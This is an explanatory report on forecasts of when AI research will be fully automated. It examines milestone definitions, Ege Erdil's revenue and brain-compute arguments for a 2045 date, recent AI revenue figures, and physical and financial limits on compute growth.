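# Fully automated AI research by 2045: the long-timelines forecast and its assumptions

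## What "fully automated by 2045" means

AI research and development (AI R&D) is fully automated when AI systems do every task involved in making better AI, so that removing the human researchers would not slow progress. No company has reached this point. Forecasters want to know when one will, because it could then set a very large number of automated researchers to work on its next system, and AI might improve much faster than it does now. Published dates range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century. The 2045 date comes from a 2025 forecast about a broader milestone, the automation of all work that people can do remotely, so applying it to AI research requires an added assumption.

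### What AI researchers do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into four activities. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. They run the experiments, and for large ones they must spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure, and sometimes step in during a training run. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

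Forecasters call skill at choosing ideas and experiments "research taste". It matters because testing an idea takes computing power, and a company has a limited amount for its researchers' experiments. This "experiment compute" excludes the computing power used for final training runs and for serving users.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D. By that definition, the leading companies were already automating their research in 2025. Full automation is a much stronger condition, and the tasks it covers can change. Chan and colleagues note that as AI takes over more of the work, people may shift towards verifying the design and running of experiments. Full automation would then have to include that verification, since it is also a research task.

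### How full is full?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes a thought experiment. Fire every member of the technical staff at the leading AI company and see how much its progress on relevant benchmarks slows. If it slows by less than 25%, she counts AI R&D as fully automated. She calls the threshold arbitrary, and places it on a longer scale with three named points:

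- **Adequacy:** AI systems can make some progress alone, however slowly. Farming has never got this far. Without people the tractors would stand idle, so the loss from removing people is still 100%.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed the work up. Chess is already like this, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

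A hypothetical example shows how far apart these milestones can be. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 40 with the people alone and 50 with the AI alone. The company has reached parity, because removing the AI would reduce progress by 60 units and removing the people would reduce it by 50. For full automation, the AI alone would have to produce more than 75 units by Cotra's threshold, or all 100 in the strict sense, where removing the researchers doesn't slow progress at all.

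In April 2026 Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and thought parity might take another couple and supremacy one more. The same forecast could therefore give an answer of "about two years" or "about five", depending on the milestone. She also separates AI research from AI production (the chips, factories and power plants), where she expects people to be needed for longer.

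Other forecasters count tasks instead. Tom Davidson's model, as described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), splits AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more AI development it takes to get from automating 20% of them to automating 100%. If a project needs 100 days of sequential work and AI does 99 of them instantly, people still need a day to do the rest, so the project can go at most 100 times faster. At 90%, the limit is ten times. A company that had automated 99% of its research tasks would still come to a halt if it removed its people, because nobody would do the remaining 1%.

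A chart from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much of its research work AI does at each of several levels of autonomy. The share at the highest level, level 5, was 0%. Commenting on the chart, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. If he is right, AI research will still need researchers after AI can do 100% of the listed tasks, even if the forecast for those tasks is correct.

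### The competing milestones

Much recent forecasting uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The table lists them alongside the others in common use.

| Milestone | When it counts as reached | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Choose ideas, interpret experiments, and some of the coding |
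| 99% of tasks automated | AI can do 99 in every 100 AI R&D tasks | The remaining 1%, which can hold up everything else |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Any research where a mixed team beats AI alone |
| Fully automated AI R&D | Removing the human researchers would not slow progress | Nothing that AI research needs |
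| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work | Physical work |
| Full automation of remote work | AI can do everything that people can do remotely | Physical work |

AC and SAR are both defined by whether AI alone can match people alone. A team of people and AI might still do better. The AI Futures Project has also described SAR more strongly, as AI that makes all human researchers obsolete, which would be full automation in the strict sense.

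Each forecast date applies only to the row it was made for. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2028 for AC, which concerns programming, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Rob Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that coding is only one part of AI research, and that it takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. He thinks messy, long-running parts of the job could lag behind by many years.

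Small differences in wording also matter at the far end of the table. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. AI researchers are a tiny fraction of remote workers, so their jobs could easily be among the 1% not replaced.

### Time horizon and effective compute

To put a date on AC, the AI Futures Project at first extrapolated the time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model with a time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds on about a third of tasks as long as its time horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to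 24 hours, and METR was struggling to write standard tasks long enough to test them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, drives most of these forecasts. Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of computing power yields, and it rises as algorithms improve. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute goes up thirtyfold. The definition needs an agreed measure of capability, since "three times as efficient" means reaching the same score with a third of the computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that treating training compute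 as one number that determines capability is getting harder to defend.

That update also relies on uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at the leading companies were coding about twice as fast with AI in August 2026, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of about twenty.

### Where 2045 comes from

In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance of it within ten. Ege Erdil had recently left Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He based the estimate on the growth of AI revenue and a comparison of the world's chips with its human brains. That month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when to expect an AI that could replace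 a remote worker. Erdil said "around 2045", meaning an AI that could do "literally everything" people can do remotely. His co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, guessed about five years sooner.

None of this was a forecast for AI research in particular. Deriving one from a forecast for all remote work takes two steps. First, people can do AI research remotely, so an AI that can do all remote work can, almost by definition, do AI research, and the research milestone should come no later than the remote-work one. It could come much earlier, and many forecasters think it will, because AI is unusually good at code and AI companies want to automate this job more than any other. Erdil's second step is to argue that it won't, because automating AI R&D should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Real workplaces are messy, he argued, and a researcher's job involves far more than writing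 code and reasoning about results. He made the same point to Patel about travel agents, who book flights and hotels but spend most of their time on other things.

So the 2045 date for AI research is an inference, and even on Erdil's own premises it is at the late end of the implied range. He acknowledged that the second step is uncertain, calling his arguments against a sudden software-driven acceleration "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months with little growth in computing power.

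A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for human-level AI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project. The first is close to 2045, but the 2045 date is not itself a survey result. That date has not always counted as late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord uses Erdil's forecast as the example of long timelines, but he recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years.

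### Two readings of "by 2045"

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone, properly stated as a probability for each year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for example, Ryan Greenblatt put a little under 30% on full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028. Together, these probabilities form the forecaster's distribution. Its median is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, and its mode is the single most likely year.

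In AI forecasts, the most likely year and the median can be years apart. The milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed almost without limit, so the probability is concentrated in the near future, with a long tail over later decades. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027* after their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, had a median of mid-2032 for AC. He gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027, five years before his median, and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085, more than fifty years after his median. A forecaster with a fairly short timeline could therefore think it quite possible that programmers would still be needed in 2045.

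"Fully automated by 2045" can mean that the milestone arrives in 2045 or earlier, or that it takes until about 2045. An arrival in 2027 would make the first claim true and the second badly wrong. Evidence of fast progress therefore makes the first claim more likely and the second less likely. The second claim is the one that separates long timelines from short ones, since Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept the first.

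A median of 2045 is a weaker claim than the second one. In 2025, Erdil gave a 30% probability to arrival before 2035, 20% to the following ten years and 50% to later dates. Arrival in 2034 would therefore have surprised him only somewhat.

The date of full automation is also separate from the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff lasts from a few months to a year or two, and a slow one lasts years or decades. A forecast in which AI matched human researchers in 2044 and far exceeded them in 2045 would combine a long timeline with a fast takeoff. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, improving its own software at an accelerating rate with little growth in computing power.

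Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts would not be proved wrong if a government slowed the companies down. Erdil attached no such condition to 2045, and this difference affects any comparison of their dates.

As of December 2026, 2045 is an unusually late forecast among specialists. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has also moved his forecast earlier, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

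## How revenue and brain-compute estimates lead to 2045

Erdil supported his median of about 20 years with two calculations short enough to redo by hand. In the first, he estimated how much AI would earn if it did all the world's remote work, and how long AI revenue would take to grow that large. In the second, he estimated when the world's AI chips would have more computing power than all human brains combined.

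Erdil began with revenue because no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. A forecaster has to extend some other trend, and the choice of trend can greatly change the forecast. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. Erdil preferred the revenue of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells to both the big technology companies and AI laboratories.

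### The revenue target

Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay. Jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. In an economy of about $27 trillion, those jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output, so Erdil multiplied by four to get $30 trillion. He then reduced this to $20 trillion, because such jobs make up a smaller share of pay in most other countries, and used that figure as the annual revenue corresponding to full automation of remote work.

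This target could be far too high. An AI that did a job for a tenth of the wage would bring in a tenth of the revenue. Erdil expected AI to be no cheaper than people at first, but his reasons come from the brain calculation, so the two calculations are not independent. Nvidia also receives only part of what customers spend on AI, since laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre builders take the rest. But wages rise over time, and if global pay for remote work grew by 3% a year, the target would be about $36 trillion by 2045.

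### Seven doublings

In early 2025 Nvidia was taking in about $160 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion would take seven doublings. If growth stayed constant, each doubling would take a little over a year, which gives Erdil's figure of seven to eight years and a date of 2032 or 2033.

Erdil thought constant growth was unrealistic, because revenue that grows this fast usually slows as it gets larger. Nvidia's growth already looked linear, with annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) rising by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he thought much too pessimistic. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Erdil instead assumed that it falls by about 30% with each doubling, which is between constant and linear growth.

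The slowdown compounds. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1/0.7 years, or about 1.4, the third takes 2.0 and the seventh takes 8.5. Together they take 26 years, compared with seven at constant growth. More generally, if the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling and the first doubling takes *T* years, then *n* doublings take

*T* × [1 + 1/(1−*f*) + 1/(1−*f*)² + … + 1/(1−*f*)ⁿ⁻¹] years.

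The table applies this formula with a first doubling of one year. The last column starts again from Nvidia's revenue in October 2026.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings | Year Nvidia reaches $20 trillion, starting from early 2025 | Year it does so, starting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 2032 | 2032 |
| 10% | 10 years | 2034 | 2033 |
| 20% | 15 years | 2040 | 2036 |
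| 30% | 26 years | 2051 | 2040 |
| 40% | 52 years | 2077 | 2050 |

Erdil acknowledged that the exact percentage affects the date, but wrote that any slowdown would give a multi-decade timeline. That is too strong, since a 10% fall gives ten years and a 20% fall gives fifteen. A date of 2045 requires a fall of about 25%, or a 30% fall with a first doubling of only nine months. The revenue data don't establish 30% as the right figure, and a forecaster could defend 20% or 40% about as well.

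Errors in the target also shift the date more when growth slows. If the right target were $10 trillion, Nvidia would need one fewer doubling. It would reach the target a year earlier at constant growth, but eight and a half years earlier with a 30% fall.

### The internet before and after 2000

Erdil uses the internet as an example of a sudden slowdown. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. Revenue today is below $10 trillion, which he counts as at most two more doublings after inflation. The growth rate fell roughly tenfold after the dotcom boom.

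This shows that a young industry's growth can collapse, but the internet's growth doesn't fit the 30% rule. Internet revenue doubled about ten times at a roughly steady pace and then slowed abruptly. If its growth rate had fallen by 30% with each doubling, those ten doublings would have taken 80 years. Nvidia needed only seven doublings from early 2025 to reach the target, so a slowdown like the internet's could come before or after that point.

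The comparison helps Erdil more on size. At $800 billion, internet revenue was only 2% or 3% of world output. Nvidia's revenue would have to keep growing until it reached nearly a fifth of what the world produced when he wrote, and the internet is not a precedent for annual doubling on that scale.

He thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output will pay for more chips and factories and growth will accelerate, so he doesn't expect AI to stall for good as the internet did. Because this acceleration could begin only after broad automation, it doesn't bring his date forward by much.

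### Matching the world's brains

For the second calculation, Erdil projected the price of computing power. He estimated that if chips keep improving at their present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or roughly 10²⁶ per second.

He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Eight billion brains would then perform 8 × 10²⁴, and AI would have about ten times that computing power. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth of the human total.

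The comparison matters only if AI needs about as much computation as the people it replaces. Erdil argued that it would need at least that much at first. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He expected computers' advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that evolution has prepared people for. AI models also need more data than people to learn the same thing.

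Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands. If the true figure were 10¹⁷, AI would need 100 times as much computing power to match humanity. If spending stayed at $10 trillion a year and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, this would delay the match by about 17 years. A figure of 10¹³ would bring it forward by the same amount.

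Matching the brain's computation has also not been enough to match human ability. Besiroglu told Patel that a human brain uses perhaps 10²⁴ operations to learn what it knows, and that the largest AI training runs had recently passed that number. The resulting models still could not do most people's jobs. This supports Erdil's view that AI uses computation less efficiently than brains do. It also means that AI may not match workers in the same year that chips match the brain's computing power.

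Erdil's argument concerns people who do remote work, but his total counts everyone alive, including children, farmers and people who are asleep. If a billion people do remote work for a quarter of the hours in a year, matching them would take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of his figure. An Epoch AI analysis that Wiblin lists found that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. If that growth continued from the 2024 level, capacity would match the remote workers in mid-2028 and all of humanity in mid-2031.

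For AI research, the same method gives a date that has already passed. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 researchers. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, their brains perform a total of 10¹⁹, or 0.25% of what Nvidia's chips could do at the end of 2024. Even if AI needed 100 times as much computation as a person, a quarter of those chips would have been enough. Companies still needed their researchers, so a shortage of chips to run AI workers can't have been the main obstacle to automating their work. Erdil could reply that researchers also need chips for their experiments, but that is a separate argument from the brain calculation.

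Besiroglu gave Patel another rough argument for a long timeline. Over about ten years, he said, the computing power used in companies' largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. In that time AI had learned to play games, then to use language, then to reason abstractly, which is about one major ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. He suggested that AI might need several more abilities to do remote work, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and handling images and sound as people do.

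At one every three years, three more abilities would arrive by 2034. But if each ability takes another three factors of ten in computing power, those three would take nine, and Besiroglu thought that only three or four remained before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. How many arrive by then depends on whether time or computing power set the earlier pace, and the record can't separate them because both increased together over that decade.

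### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's growth has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualised, that is about $460 billion, nearly three times the level of early 2025. Over that last year, annualised revenue rose by an average of nearly $60 billion a quarter, three times the pace of the straight line.

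The 30% path is harder to rule out. If the first doubling took one year, this path gives about $450 billion for October 2026, while constant growth gives about $530 billion. The real figure is much closer to the 30% path. But on that path the growth rate should be falling, and it has risen instead. Revenue doubled in the latest year, after growing more slowly for most of 2025.

The table's last column therefore restarts from October 2026, with a first doubling that takes one year. A 30% fall now gives 2040. Erdil has since moved his median for full automation to 2040, though the match may be a coincidence.

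Growth may slow next quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, a forecast that covers an extra week and leaves out sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Adjusted from 14 weeks to the usual 13, that is about $121 billion, only 4% more than the previous quarter. However, companies often forecast cautiously, and Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests that it expects demand to keep growing.

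### OpenAI and Anthropic

The revenue of the leading AI laboratories has grown faster than Nvidia's, though less steadily. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. By October 31 its annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

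OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, about twice its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). It was about $50 billion at the end of September and had not grown by the end of November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the company's quarterly performance nearly 20% below its internal projections.

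The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion by Anthropic's method.

Erdil had expected much slower growth. In November 2023 he guessed that leading laboratories might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. Both companies were inside that range by late 2026, seven years early. He had already noticed the error by early 2025, when he and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts. Erdil said he had probably learned more from his pessimism about revenue than from anything else over the previous year. He had cut his estimate for remote work from 40 years to 30, and by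 April he had cut it to 20.

Besiroglu told Patel that OpenAI had about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion a year in revenue. He said that this would not change his view hugely, but that at $500 billion he would update "quite a lot". OpenAI's revenue is a tenth of that. Anthropic would pass $500 billion around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but its growth rate had just fallen by two thirds.

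The leading AI laboratories' revenue is growing faster than Nvidia's, which gives an earlier date if that growth continues. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the leading laboratory's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, Anthropic's $81 billion in revenue would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in late 2029, more than two years before Nvidia's would at constant growth. But if the growth rate falls by 30% each time revenue doubles, Anthropic would reach $20 trillion in 2041 and Nvidia in 2040. The assumed slowdown affects the date much more than the choice of company does.

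There is good reason to expect some slowdown, because companies are buying chips well ahead of the income from them. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $130 billion a year, while Nvidia takes in $460 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. If investors lost confidence in future AI income, chip sales could fall before AI's abilities reached any limit.

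### Revenue per chip

Erdil also pointed out that AI's revenue per chip had stayed roughly flat since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, even as AI improved. In early 2025 the industry was earning about $10,000 a year for each H100, an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a standard unit. This was close to world output per person, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same as his estimate for a brain. He expected no dramatic rise in revenue per H100 before AI had automated much of the economy, and said a fall by 2030 would not surprise him.

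A rough check is possible for 2026. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of no more than about $26 billion. A year later they had about $130 billion, five times as much. If the world's computing capacity doubled every seven months, it grew about 3.3 times in that year, so the two companies' revenue per unit of that capacity rose by roughly half.

That may overstate the change for the industry as a whole, since the two companies could have taken business from others. The same growth rate would put the world's stock at about 35 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. The industry would need revenue of $350 billion a year to earn $10,000 on each, and OpenAI and Anthropic bring in well under half of that. Erdil's flat trend may have ended, but these figures aren't enough to show that it has.

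Even if revenue per chip were flat, that would be weak evidence that AI had not become more useful, because competing laboratories have to pass some of their efficiency gains on to customers as lower prices. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cut Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

### Revenue and research ability

Erdil likes revenue as a measure because it is objective. Customers pay for AI that helps with real work, whereas a model can do very well on mathematics or programming tests and still be unable to do an ordinary job. Revenue is a reasonable way to track the automation of the whole economy, but it is a weaker measure of the automation of AI research, because a laboratory could automate its own research without selling that ability.

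Paying 10,000 AI researchers $1 million each would take $10 billion a year, one two-thousandth of the $20 trillion target. Anthropic's revenue is already eight times that $10 billion, and its staff still do research. AI can bring in high revenue from many ordinary uses, and one company could have an AI that does excellent research internally even while revenue is low. Erdil himself told Patel that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, so a large market for something does not show that it will transform the economy.

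The AI Futures Project uses revenue to address the question more directly. Its forecasters relate the leading laboratory's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. They extend this relationship to guess how much a laboratory would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

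This method gave an AC date close to those from the forecasters' two other methods, which use time horizons and coding uplift. Combining all three with their judgement, they reached medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They weighted uplift most heavily because it is hard to say what revenue would correspond to AC. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a laboratory uses to serve customers. They get much earlier dates than Erdil from the same kind of evidence because they extend a faster-growing series to a narrower milestone.

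Erdil assumes that AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and his revenue calculation gives a date for automating it only if that is true. If research is easier to automate, AI could take it over long before revenue reached $20 trillion.

His former company, Mechanize, has also started with programming. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks such as debugging an application, and sells them to the leading laboratories for training. By 2026 its stated focus was automating software engineering. Besiroglu made his forecast in April 2025, before most of the revenue growth described here.

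## How fast computing power can keep growing

The computing power Nvidia sells has grown faster than its revenue, because each generation of chips does more per dollar. Since 2020 the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Another 19 years at that rate would multiply it by about 20 trillion. Growth has to slow well before 2045, so a forecaster has to judge when, by how much, and how that would affect AI progress.

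### Where the growth comes from

A company can put more computing power into a training run by spending more money, buying chips that do more operations per dollar, taking a larger share of the world's chips, or extending the run.

| Source of growth | Latest measured rate | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5 times a year | Until it becomes a large part of economic output |
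| Operations per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023; 1.35 times over a longer period | Probably well past 2030 |
| Share of chips | OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 | A one-time gain of five to seven times |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times a year since 2020 | Until runs last about nine months |

The sources overlap because a longer run also costs more, so multiplying all four would count some growth twice. The first two are enough to explain the total, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into physical parts. Each year, the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41.

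The 49% annual gain in operations per dollar is based on sales of 24 kinds of AI chip between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar improved very little until mid-2024, then rose at an annual rate of roughly 100% as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years that include one large jump are a weak basis for a forecast to 2045. Over 19 years, growth of 49% a year would multiply operations per dollar by nearly 2,000, but growth of 35% a year would multiply them by only 300.

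Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a run that starts later with better chips and algorithms will outperform one that goes on too long. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects the trend to reach it around 2027. Runs may have already stopped lengthening. According to *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, recent reports suggest that they had settled at about two months. Going from two months to nine would still give a one-time 4.5-fold increase in training compute.

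The leading laboratories have also grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their computing power while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% of the total within five years and could then grow only as fast as the industry.

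The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but growth has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, which is a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

### Spending and the size of the economy

In July, the largest technology companies expected to spend about $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). In April, Goldman had put their quarterly spending at just over $130 billion (2026, *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*), so they had to increase spending sharply to reach $745 billion.

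A Bloomberg count from the end of October put future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Leases account for $1.3 trillion of this and other purchases for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. In July, The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gave a lower total. These figures are a poor guide to spending in any one year, since some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. The commitments also cover things other than data centres, such as consumer hardware and content licences.

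The commitments make a sudden stop less likely over the next few years, but they don't show that spending can keep growing at its recent rate of about 70% a year. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If this spending grew by 70% a year while the economy grew by 3%, it would pass 10% of world output in about 2031 and 100% by 2036.

Finance could become a problem much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by the five big companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they take in. Oracle started doing so first and expects to stop in 2028. Further growth therefore depends on borrowing, outside investors or rapidly rising AI revenue.

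Growth at the leading laboratories would be even harder to pay for once they held most of the world's AI chips. For their computing power to quadruple every year while chips improved by 49% a year, the world's spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $20 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. That exception hardly applies to a late forecast like Erdil's, in which growth accelerates after most of the economy has been automated.

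Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, most of the remaining growth comes from better hardware. If the economy grows by 3% a year and chips improve by 35% a year, the computing power that companies buy would grow by 39% a year, compared with 150% now. At 39%, it would double about every two years. The total stock of computing power would grow faster at first, because each year's purchases are large compared with the chips already in use.

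### Packaging, memory, power and construction

Spending can't increase computing power faster than suppliers can make chips and builders can put up data centers to house them. An AI chip needs logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the tightest shortage has moved from one component to another.

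Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, increased its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses. Memory became the bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. The shortage also affects what laboratories pay. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

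Advanced logic has been easier to obtain because AI uses only a small share of the supply. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can outbid the makers of phones and PCs for the rest, which would allow roughly an eightfold increase. Beyond that, chipmakers would have to build new factories as fast as AI needs them.

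Electricity is another limit. The power used by the largest training runs has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, it will rise from over 100 megawatts in 2025 to about 10 gigawatts in 2030, which only the largest power plants produce. Delivering that much power to one place would be very difficult, but companies can spread a run over several sites. They can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, or from solar panels with batteries.

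AI's total use of electricity leaves more room for growth. Epoch AI projects that it will multiply by about 1.6 each year, which would bring AI to 1.2% of world demand in 2030. If it doubled each year instead, the share would be 2.4%. Neither rate could last until 2045, because even at 1.6 times a year, AI would need all of the world's electricity by about 2040.

Larger computing projects take longer to build, with each tenfold increase in spending adding roughly a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and take delivery of up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A project costing $10 billion to $30 billion may also need a power plant, which takes two to three years, and at $300 billion the industry would need new chip factories,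 which take four to five years.

These delays slow growth if investors want to see the return on one project before they pay for a much larger one. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. At the growth rate at the time, 2.2 times a year, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

Investors have so far been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The laboratories increased their spending this quickly partly by renting chips that other companies had already ordered, so the argument may still hold for the industry as a whole.

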